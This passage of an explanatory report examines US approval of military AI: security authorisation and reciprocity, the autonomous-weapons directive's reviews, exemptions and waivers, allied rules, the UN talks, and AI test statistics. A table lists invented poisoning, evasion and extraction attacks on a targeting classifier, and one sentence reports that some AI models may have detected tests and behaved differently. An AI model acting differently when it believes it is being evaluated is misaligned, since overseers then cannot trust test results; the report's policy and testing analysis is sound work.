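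*Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, also focuses on secrecy. It covers how agencies handle classified and sensitive information when they use AI tools, but not whether the tools give correct answers.

A broader policy, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), called for AI that performs well enough for staff to trust, and for uses that comply with the law. The framework accompanied a Biden memorandum. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its "associated guidance", so the framework appears to have lapsed in June 2026.

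NSPM-11 ordered the CNSS and the White House budget office to produce a successor by 3 September. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, though the committee may have issued one without publishing it.

Under the order, the new policy should follow the civilian rules in the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which leaves room to drop any of them. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, those rules require testing before use, a written assessment of the likely effects, continued monitoring and human oversight. If the new policy applied them to the port assistant, somebody would have to examine its answers as well as its security.

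### The dispute over speed

Critics of the ATO process argue that its delays lead to deaths. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that software was to blame for civilian deaths, and that fixes for known faults were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one anonymous account, and outsiders cannot check whether the fixes would have saved anyone. But it is plausible that delaying fixes could lead to deaths, and Hegseth now classes slow approvals as an operational risk.

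Delay can also weaken security. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that long approvals hold back more secure designs on the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Amazon would gain from faster approvals, but the argument is sound because attackers can exploit a vulnerability while the patch for it awaits approval.

The Pentagon hopes that AI will shorten the paperwork. It is testing agents that automate parts of the process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. The agents could save staff a lot of writing, but the danger is that one model writes a convincing description of a control, another model approves the description, and nobody checks whether the control works.

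Reciprocity saves more time but can spread a mistake. Suppose the operators of ten networks want to use the port assistant, which has a serious flaw, and any one assessment has a 10% chance of missing that flaw.

| Arrangement | Average number of networks with the flaw | Chance that all ten have it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reuse one assessment | 1 | 10% |
| Ten independent assessments, with no sharing of results | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
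| All ten reuse the results of two independent assessments | 0.1 | 1% |

Reusing one assessment for ten networks does no more damage on average than carrying out ten separate assessments, but the damage comes all at once, and an enemy who finds a flaw it missed can attack all ten networks together. In practice, assessors also use the same checklists and tend to miss the same things, so ten separate assessments offer less protection than the table indicates.

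Reusing assessments is riskier when programmes can choose their authorising official. Suppose assessments under the strictest official miss 5% of serious flaws and those under the most lenient miss 30%. A programme team in a hurry then has a reason to start with the lenient official. Under reciprocity, all ten networks rely on that official's assessment, and the chance that a serious flaw reaches all of them rises from 10% to 30%.

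Carroll favours faster authorisation, with safeguards. Under her proposal, any valid authority to operate would let all the services use a system at once, as long as the system met a published list of critical controls and AI agents kept attacking it to look for weaknesses. She would exclude nuclear command systems, nuclear submarines and next-generation fighters. She rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip compliance before authorisation, because a financial penalty cannot undo a leak.

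Her published list would reduce the advantage of going to a lenient official, since everyone would have to meet the same minimum. But her exclusions are based on the type of platform and don't account for how many networks share a component, which the risk from reciprocity depends on. A language model that serves fifty Secret networks would not be on her list, although one flaw in it could expose all fifty.

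The second independent assessment in the table would address this problem with one extra review instead of nine. The Pentagon could require it only when a component is about to spread beyond a few networks. The first office could start work in the meantime, so an urgent tool would not have to wait.

Some flaws will still get through, so the government also needs a fast way to withdraw a model everywhere. Under NSPM-12, the director of the National Security Agency can issue an emergency directive ordering agencies to act against a serious threat to their systems. To use this power, the director has to know which networks run the model, but the inventories NSPM-12 requires need only count an agency's systems. Adding the name and version of every AI model to those inventories would make a recall much quicker.

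## How autonomous weapons are approved

An authority to operate covers the security of a weapon's computers. American officials decide separately whether the weapon is lawful, whether it may choose its own targets and whether it is worth buying.

| Approval | Main question | Who decides | Which weapons need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war review | Can armed forces use the weapon lawfully? | Government lawyers | All |
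| Senior review | Should the military have this weapon if it can choose its own targets? | Three top Pentagon officials, at each of two stages | Autonomous weapons, with exemptions |
| Acquisition decision | Is the weapon needed, affordable and ready for the next stage? | The official responsible for the programme | All that the Pentagon develops or buys |

### The law-of-war review

Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. A rocket that might land anywhere in a city fails the last test.

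Whether lawyers approve an autonomous weapon depends on its software and surroundings. A loitering munition might recognise rocket launchers reliably in open desert but confuse them with lorries in a town, so lawyers might approve it only for the desert. They assess the weapon in its intended use, not each attack, so a commander could still use an approved munition unlawfully, for example by sending it to search for targets along a road crowded with refugees.

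Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and of modifications to either. The United States carries out these reviews under its own policy, while Britain and Australia must do so under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol.

### The senior review

Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. All three reviewers must approve at each stage.

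In the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, when officials commit to full engineering work. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making the weapon available for operations, even as a prototype, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A team can therefore settle much of a drone's design before the review for formal development, and can fly a prototype in exercises without the review for fielding.

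The reviewers have to verify different things at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls and the training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits that the commander and operator intend | No separate finding |
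| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate finding |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises both the chance and the consequences | Protections are in place, and a monitoring regime watches for changes |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
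| Training and controls | No separate finding | Operators understand the system and have clear procedures to switch its functions on and off |
| AI | Plans are in place to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The directive sets no pass mark for any of these findings. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but specifies none. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the standard of "appropriate" human judgment was deliberately vague, because the right amount depends on where and how a weapon operates. That vagueness is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's gun and a drone, but it means two groups of reviewers could disagree about the same weapon.

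The gaps in the right-hand column matter most for weapons that a company has already developed. The directive requires both reviews when the Pentagon develops and then fields a weapon, which suggests that an off-the-shelf drone needs only the second. In that case, the senior officials would never have to make a separate finding about the drone's limits of time and area or its risk to bystanders. General design rules and testing would still apply, but adding both findings to the second review would be safer, especially now that NSPM-11 encourages agencies to use commercial technology.

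A working group supports the reviewers and can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs the review. Its members come from policy, research, acquisition, law, testing, AI and the Joint Staff, and must be government employees or serving military personnel.

The reviewers have some ties to the programmes they judge. The research under secretary, Emil Michael, also oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons, and he led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. Requiring three approvals reduces any one reviewer's influence, but all three work under a secretary who wants faster fielding.

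### Exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | The weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously | A homing missile fired at a tank that an operator has picked |
| Defences for bases and crewed platforms | An operator supervises, the targets are materiel, and the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
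| Defences for deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises, and the targets are materiel | A gun on an uncrewed supply boat |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons | The targets are materiel | A jammer that disables drones |

"Materiel" means military equipment and supplies, not people. A missile clearly qualifies, but a crewed speedboat is harder to classify because a weapon that sinks the boat may also kill the crew. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the term and does not address this case.

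Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, the exemption for uncrewed vessels does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. An uncrewed boat's gun could therefore qualify even if a person had plenty of time to choose the target as the threat approached. This is hard to justify, since no one on board would die if the boat were lost.

A weapon exempt from senior review still needs a law-of-war review, testing and an acquisition decision. The directive also calls for acquisition rules requiring officials to record why the weapon is exempt, both before formal development and again before fielding. This record is important because the senior reviewers may never see the weapon.

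### Waivers for urgent need

Any of the four officials who take part in the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Suppose a war begins, the enemy jams every data link, and commanders want a munition that can hunt rocket launchers without an operator. The Vice Chairman could request a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary could allow the munition to be used without the three approvals.

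The waiver covers the senior review but not the separate requirements for legal review, testing and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. However, the directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review after the emergency ends.

NSPM-11 limits exceptions to its rules on AI contracts to one year, which is stricter than the policy on weapons waivers, even though contracts are less dangerous. A similar limit on weapons waivers would still let commanders respond to an emergency, but would prevent a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

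### A ship's missile defence

A ship's automatic gun that has 50 seconds to stop ten missiles is an autonomous weapon because it chooses each target and fires by itself. The US Navy has had such guns, called Phalanx, since 1980.

The gun is exempt as long as it defends a crewed ship, it attacks only materiel and an operator supervises it. The exemption is sensible because the crew could not select each incoming missile as a target in time.

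Operator supervision is the weakest part of the case for the exemption. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the gun misidentifies a friendly helicopter as a missile, the first burst may already do unacceptable damage, and the operator has about four seconds to notice the error. Before claiming the exemption, programme officials should have trial results showing how often a trained operator stops a mistaken engagement in time.

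If the crew wanted the gun to choose targets among small boats in a busy harbour, the exemption might no longer apply, because people would be on board the targets and the attack might not be time-critical. The ship's combatant commander would then need to make sure the senior review had approved this use.

### A drone that picks its own targets

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. An operator can choose where to send such a drone and what kind of radar to attack, but a kind of radar is not a "specific target group". If the Pentagon bought the Harpy today to attack enemy air defences, no exemption would apply and the drone would need the senior review.

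The munition over the valley is exempt from these reviews in its original form because an operator has to confirm each target. Without that requirement, it would count as autonomous and need both reviews. The first reviewers would ask how a commander sets the area and the time limit, what happens when a lorry resembles a launcher, and whether the test plan includes smoke, jamming and decoys. Before fielding, the second reviewers would want test results, a completed legal review, and crews who could explain the conditions in which the munition fails.

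A munition that can work either way, like Anduril's Altius drone, is a harder case because the exemption depends on how officials *intend* the weapon to work. A service could buy a munition with dormant autonomous software and skip the senior review if nobody plans to use that software.

The directive forbids commanders to switch on autonomous mode without approval, but they will be most tempted to do so when jamming cuts the link and they would otherwise lose the munition. An enforcement gate could prevent unapproved use by keeping the mode locked until it receives a code that officials issue after the review. The Pentagon could make such a gate a condition of the exemption.

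A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Moving a munition from desert to city would probably qualify. Retraining its image classifier might not, even if repeated retraining could eventually produce a weapon quite unlike the one the reviewers approved. It would help if each approval named the software version and specified how much the weapon's behaviour could change before it needed another review.

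### Software that assigns targets to other weapons

A program might combine pictures from many drones, find twelve rocket launchers and assign each to the nearest munition or artillery battery. The program contains no explosive and may run on a server hundreds of kilometres away.

The munitions can remain semi-autonomous if a commander approves each pairing, because a person has then selected the targets. If the program sends its choices straight to the munitions and they attack, they do not qualify as semi-autonomous, because the directive requires that "an operator" select their targets and defines an operator as a person. The program and munitions together are therefore autonomous on a plain reading of the 2023 text, and using them to attack launchers fits no exemption.

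But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". An office that bought the program as ordinary software could argue that the program is exempt, and the office that owns the munition could reply that the munition already has its approvals. The directive does require a review when a modification turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, and connecting the munition to the program should count as such a modification. However, it doesn't specify which office has to notice the change and request the review.

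The cleanest solution is to review the connection between the software and the weapon. The two offices would have to jointly submit the combined system for review before the software could send targets to the weapon without a person's approval. Until the review was complete, an enforcement gate at the connection could block any target that a person had not approved.

### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. No revision appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may know of changes that have not been made public.

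The White House said little about what should change. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and operational authorities, and be consistent with the memorandum's wider policy. That policy calls for both fewer barriers to deployment and rigorous testing, so an official could use it to defend either a shorter or a stricter senior review.

The previous revision expanded the 2012 original from 15 pages to 24, with additions including a flow chart and the working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) also concluded that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

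The Pentagon will have to review the next version of its policy every year. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology can be outdated after six months. Annual reviews would help keep the policy current, but weapons programmes often last for years, so a drone could pass its first review under one version and reach its second several versions later. Each new version should therefore specify which weapons keep their existing approvals.

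Officials also describe the current rules inaccurately. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this, and the ship's gun, for example, can fire without an operator in the loop. Horowitz had already complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and others often cite a requirement that does not exist. If the revision did require an operator in the loop, it would tighten US policy considerably.

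Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that he is not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He also said that Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions to use force. He helped design the process, so he has reason to think well of it, and the public has little evidence to check his judgment against. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no known official statement that it hasn't.

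### Two proposals for the definition

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want the revision to cover targeting software explicitly. The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that delivers the force, although the decision to strike may come from software that commands hundreds of them. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator".

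Bondar and Mande draw mostly on evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single strike by a small piloted drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through software called Delta. Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over more decisions because people cannot keep up with so many machines.

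They are right about the gap in practice, but as they acknowledge, the existing definition already describes what a weapon does. Their new wording would change more than they discuss. Replacing intended use with capability would improve the directive by covering the munition with the dormant autonomous mode. But they also want it to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that sorts satellite pictures or sends fuel to a battery. If the senior officials had to review hundreds of such programs, they would have less time to review the munition that seeks targets by itself.

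CSIS also wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy in its exercises now. It warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", but states elsewhere in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. The case for experiments does not depend on which is correct. The 2023 directive already allows experiments before the fielding review, so the Pentagon could follow this advice without weakening its approvals.

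Just Security argues for a narrower update that would keep the directive's main definitions and clarify two points. The first is how closely a "specific target group" has to be defined, for example when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive. The second is where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack fit, since the directive was written around individual weapons.

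The narrower update would probably do more good for less effort. A few worked examples in the directive could settle the case of the scattered tanks, and a rule on connections between software and weapons would cover the most dangerous part of the CSIS proposal. But Just Security does not propose exact wording, and clearer categories alone would not make anyone submit a program for review.

### Faster fielding

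Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 appeared to ask how the Pentagon will prevent a hurried revision from causing friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also argues that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians in an allied country, that country may withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

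This argument should carry weight even with officials whose main concern is military power. The current directive partly addresses this concern by requiring reviewers to consider enemy interference at both stages. But it does not require anyone to brief a host country before autonomous weapons arrive, which Gallego also asks about. Another of his questions is about friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, so he and CSIS both see a risk in the software behind the weapon, although CSIS wants to move faster.

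Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September intended to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. The memo told reviewers to treat delays as operational risks and made a counter-drone task force the central store of technical data and hazard assessments for weapon safety reviews. Sharing this data should save time without lowering standards, because reviewers don't have to repeat others' work.

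The counter-drone memo requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrected copy, dated 5 November, sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. It also removes a line about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy. The Pentagon did not explain the correction, which may only reflect a reorganisation.

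Many counter-drone weapons would qualify for an exemption from the senior review, so lower-level safety and legal reviews are especially important for them. Reviewers currently create a record of risk when they reject an unsafe weapon, but not when they approve one. The Pentagon could correct this by also recording approvals that later lead to accidents or near misses.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could create a different gap. Vincent reports that its organisers are to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December. Under the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit weapons for senior review. The new command would not be on that list, even if it bought its own drones. Its commander would still be barred from using unapproved weapons, but the revision should also require the command to request approval.

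A proposal published in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, would embed legal and operational advisers in the companies that build autonomous weapons. The first senior review comes after much of the design work, so an adviser could catch a problem, such as a munition with no way to enter an expiry time, while it was still easy to fix. Reviewers would then find fewer faults late, which would speed up approval.

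An adviser who has spent two years with a design team may find it hard to tell the team that its weapon is unlawful. The advisers should therefore remain government employees and have no part in the final legal or senior review of the weapons they worked on. Small companies would benefit most from the advisers, since large contractors can already afford their own specialists.

### Britain and Australia

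*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, contains Britain's main rules on military AI. The rules cover AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation has a named Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams must assess each project's ethical risks and assign it a risk class. Riskier projects need more senior approval, and the most serious cases can go to ministers.

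In Britain, the program that assigns targets would therefore need an assessment even if everyone agreed that it was not a weapon. The ship's gun would need a level of approval that matched its risk, whereas the American system exempts it from senior review. The level of approval depends on the risk class, and a team in a hurry has a reason to choose a low one, so somebody outside the project should check the classification.

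Australia relies on Article 36 reviews and on what it calls a system of control, which it described in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. The idea is that no single decision is enough to control a weapon, so officials and commanders apply limits through the law, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting orders, and evaluate the weapon's use afterwards. The American military has most of these controls too, but Directive 3000.09 concentrates on approval before use.

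Article 36 requires governments to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that changes how an army selects its targets could count as a new method even if it is not a weapon. Britain and Australia therefore have a firmer basis for a legal review of such a program than the directive provides.

| Feature | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the special rules cover | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI throughout defence | Weapons, from design to use |
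| What leads to higher approval | The weapon can select its own targets | The project has a higher risk class | The 2019 paper sets no separate trigger for autonomy |
| Who answers for the decision | Three senior officials at each stage | A named officer in each major organisation, with higher approval for greater risks | Officials and commanders at each layer |
| Treaty duty to review new weapons | No | Yes | Yes |

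Unlike either ally's rules, US rules require top officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, against a published list of findings. This gives the public a clearer standard than a risk class or a set of layers, even if the results stay secret. Britain's risk classes are better at catching systems that don't look like weapons. The Pentagon could combine the two approaches by keeping the senior review for autonomous weapons and using risk classes to decide which targeting software also needs it.

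### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding agreement by 2026, but according to Just Security, disputes over definitions were among the main obstacles to reaching one.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

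The experts still need a definition that governments with very different weapons can accept. A definition based on a machine's capabilities could cover the munition with the dormant mode, while one based on intended use could leave it out. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

If the United States joined a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, its lawyers would have to apply the new rules in every law-of-war review, and the deputy secretary of defense could not waive them for urgent need. If the rules were nonbinding, the Pentagon could adopt them in Directive 3000.09 but could remove them at the next annual review.

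## The test evidence behind an approval

Before an autonomous weapon goes into service, senior reviewers have to find that testers assessed it in realistic conditions. The value of that finding depends on what the testers measured, how many trials they ran, and whether the weapon still uses the software that passed.

### Developmental and operational testing

*Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still building a system and can fix faults cheaply. For the munition over the valley, they might measure how often its image classifier mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher and check that the munition breaks off its attack at 14:40.

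*Operational testing* puts ordinary crews in conditions close to combat, usually with another team playing the enemy. A munition that did well in the laboratory may fail here because a tired crew enters the wrong time limit or the opposing team parks a decoy beside a bus. *Live-fire testing* examines whether a system survives an attack and whether its own weapons do the intended damage.

Officials use developmental test results to help decide whether to continue with a design. Operational test results come later, before officials decide whether to produce the weapon in quantity and, if it is autonomous, before the second senior review.

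The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for major programmes and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created the director's office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office is separate from the programmes it evaluates because a manager who wants to buy a weapon has a reason to prefer easy tests.

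### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense sets out its rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Otherwise the developers could tune a munition's classifier to the test images, even unintentionally. The hidden set must include conditions absent from the training data, and it should grow over time.

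The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures to report. Suppose 1,000 vehicles drive through the valley and 20 of them are rocket launchers. The classifier flags 19 of the launchers and 10 lorries.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all vehicles it classified correctly: 989 of 1,000, or 98.9%.
- **Recall** is the share of launchers it found: 19 of 20, or 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged vehicles that really were launchers: 19 of 29, or 66%.

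The munition classifies vehicles with almost 99% accuracy, but a third of the vehicles it would attack are lorries. A classifier that never flagged any vehicle would still be 98% accurate.

Live-fire tests must include four kinds of attack on the AI itself. The examples are invented.

| Attack | What the enemy does | Example with the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data that developers use for training or testing | Puts mislabelled pictures of launchers online |
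| Evasion | Disguises an object so that the AI misjudges it | Paints a launcher so that the classifier rates it a lorry |
| Interrogation | Questions the AI to learn how it responds | Shows hundreds of decoys to a captured munition |
| Extraction | Retrieves information from the AI | Works out which features the classifier looks for |

The manual also mentions *cognitive electronic attack*, which usually means jamming by a system that uses AI to observe its target and adapt. Such a jammer could discover the munition's 30-second recovery rule and time short bursts to exploit it. A test with a fixed jamming pattern might never reveal the weakness.

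Some degraded states, such as a failing camera during a dive, are too dangerous to test freely with real equipment. Under the manual, testers combine live systems with simulation to explore these failures. They must also examine whether operators can predict what the system will do and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

The manual's main weakness is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI. It therefore covers the munition's classifier but not an agent that learned to fly a fighter through reinforcement learning, or the generative port assistant on the Secret network. The Pentagon intends to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI mature, but it is already using generative AI on classified networks.

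The manual also leaves each programme to set its own required scores, so two offices could accept very different error rates for similar weapons.

### Methods in the 2025 guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why testers cannot test many AI components comprehensively. A small change in the input can change a model's output, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no simple meaning. Test results are therefore poor predictors of how a model will behave in conditions the tests did not cover.

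Even a short list of conditions can produce too many combinations to test. Ten conditions, such as light, smoke and jamming, with four levels each produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. *Combinatorial testing*, one of the methods in Manual 5000.101, can cover every pair of levels from different conditions in a few dozen tests. These would find a failure that smoke and low sun cause together, but could miss one that also requires jamming.

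**Simulation** lets testers try a system in more conditions. In what the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing, a real munition might fly over a test range while a crew in a simulator controls a second one and software generates the enemy's vehicles. Testers can repeat the same scene thousands of times with small changes. But they first have to compare the simulation with real flights, because its designers may have simplified something important, as the Guardrails monitor's designers did with the X-62A's controls.

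**Cognitive instrumentation** records what an autonomous system perceives, how it ranks its options and what it plans to do. If a munition abandons an attack on a real launcher, an ordinary log shows only that it turned away. A fuller log might show that the classifier's score fell to 60% when smoke crossed the image, or that the munition's two navigation systems gave positions 25 m apart. Engineers would need more training images in the first case and a better sensor in the second.

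The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that such recording can produce too much data to analyse and may still fail to explain an AI component's behaviour. For example, the classifier's log shows its score but not why smoke lowered it. The method is best at locating faults, and testers need other tools to explain a fault inside a neural network.

**Human performance standards** could serve as a pass mark. If trained crews misidentify 4% of vehicles through the same camera in the same smoke, the munition should do at least as well. The comparison has to cover the kinds of error as well as the rate, because a crew that often confuses two types of lorry may rarely mistake an ambulance for a launcher. However, the guidebook notes that suitable standards for human operators may not exist.

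**Growth curves** track failures as engineers improve the software and are used to estimate when it will be good enough. The guidebook warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment, so a curve based on flights over desert is weak evidence of how the software will perform over a town.

### Certification task by task

The guidebook on autonomous systems proposes *task-based certification*. Testers divide a mission into tasks, set measures for each, run realistic scenarios, and certify the system only for tasks it performs well enough. The system can go into limited service while they test the remaining tasks. Student pilots qualify in a similar way, first to fly alone in good weather and then, after more training and another test, to fly in cloud.

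The munition's certificate might look like this, with invented results:

| Task | Test result | Certified for |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the valley with satellite navigation | 400 flights, no failures | All terrain tested |
| Reach the valley under jamming | 60 flights over desert, one failure | Desert, with a wider safety margin |
| Attack a launcher the operator has confirmed | 90 trials in open country, no failures | Open country |
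| Attack a launcher without confirmation | No trials | Nothing |

The certificate is useful only if its limits also apply in the field, where an enforcement gate could lock uncertified tasks.

Certifying an AI model requires much denser testing than certifying a pilot. An examiner who sees a pilot land well in two crosswinds can reasonably expect a good landing in a third, because people tend to carry skills over to similar situations. An AI model may handle both winds and still fail in one between them. But identical copies of the software share one certificate, whereas every pilot has to pass separately.

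Tasks can also interact. A munition may navigate well under jamming and identify launchers well in clear conditions, but after jamming it may arrive from an unusual angle and misidentify the vehicle. The guidebook's operational and mission-based testing runs the whole mission alongside other forces and against several threats at once, and can reveal such failures.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

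A clean test record can look more reassuring than it is. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing that many trials without a failure would be less than 5%.

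| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The system's true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test has not shown that. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

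A team that ran 20 live attacks a week would need almost 29 years to complete 30,000. The team could run them far faster in simulation, but the bound would then apply to the simulated munition, and the calculation does not account for differences between the simulation and the real weapon.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the system will run. At a rate of 1%, a force that launched 500 munitions could expect five failures. At 1 in 10,000, an assistant that answered 100,000 questions a day would still get about ten of them wrong.

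### Trials that are too alike

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions in which the system will operate. Suppose the team runs its 300 trials over ten days, 30 a day. If the classifier fails only in a kind of haze that none of the ten days has, the 29 trials after the first on each day add almost no evidence about that failure.

Statisticians use a correction for such groups:

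effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The resulting bounds are only a rough guide.

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to judge from the conditions how alike the trials were. It would be better to run fewer trials each day on more days, in more places and with different crews, even though moving the team costs more than repeating a trial.

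Another difficulty is that a language model may detect a test and behave differently, as newer Anthropic models may have done in the simulated cybersecurity scenarios. If it does, even thousands of varied trials may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

An enemy does not pick conditions at random. Suppose that the classifier mistakes one decoy design in every 1,000 for a launcher, and that testers show it 300 designs at random. The chance that they see no mistake is

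0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

and they would then report a failure rate below 1%. An enemy with a captured munition could try thousands of designs, find one that works and build only that one. In the field, the classifier would then fail nearly every time it saw a decoy. More random trials would help find the design, but would not turn an average failure rate into protection against someone searching for the worst case.

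Testers therefore need a team that tries to defeat the system, with time to learn from each attempt and at least as much access as a real enemy could get. The result should include how long the team needed, what it knew and what equipment it used. "Three engineers with a captured munition needed two weeks" is more useful to a commander than a failure rate of 1%, because the commander can compare it with what the enemy can do.

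Even a strong test team may miss an attack that an enemy finds later. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have the operational test office ensure that these systems work "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association. No finite test can ensure that, but the office could realistically demand repeated attacks by independent teams and report how much effort each successful attack took.

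### Retraining and earlier results

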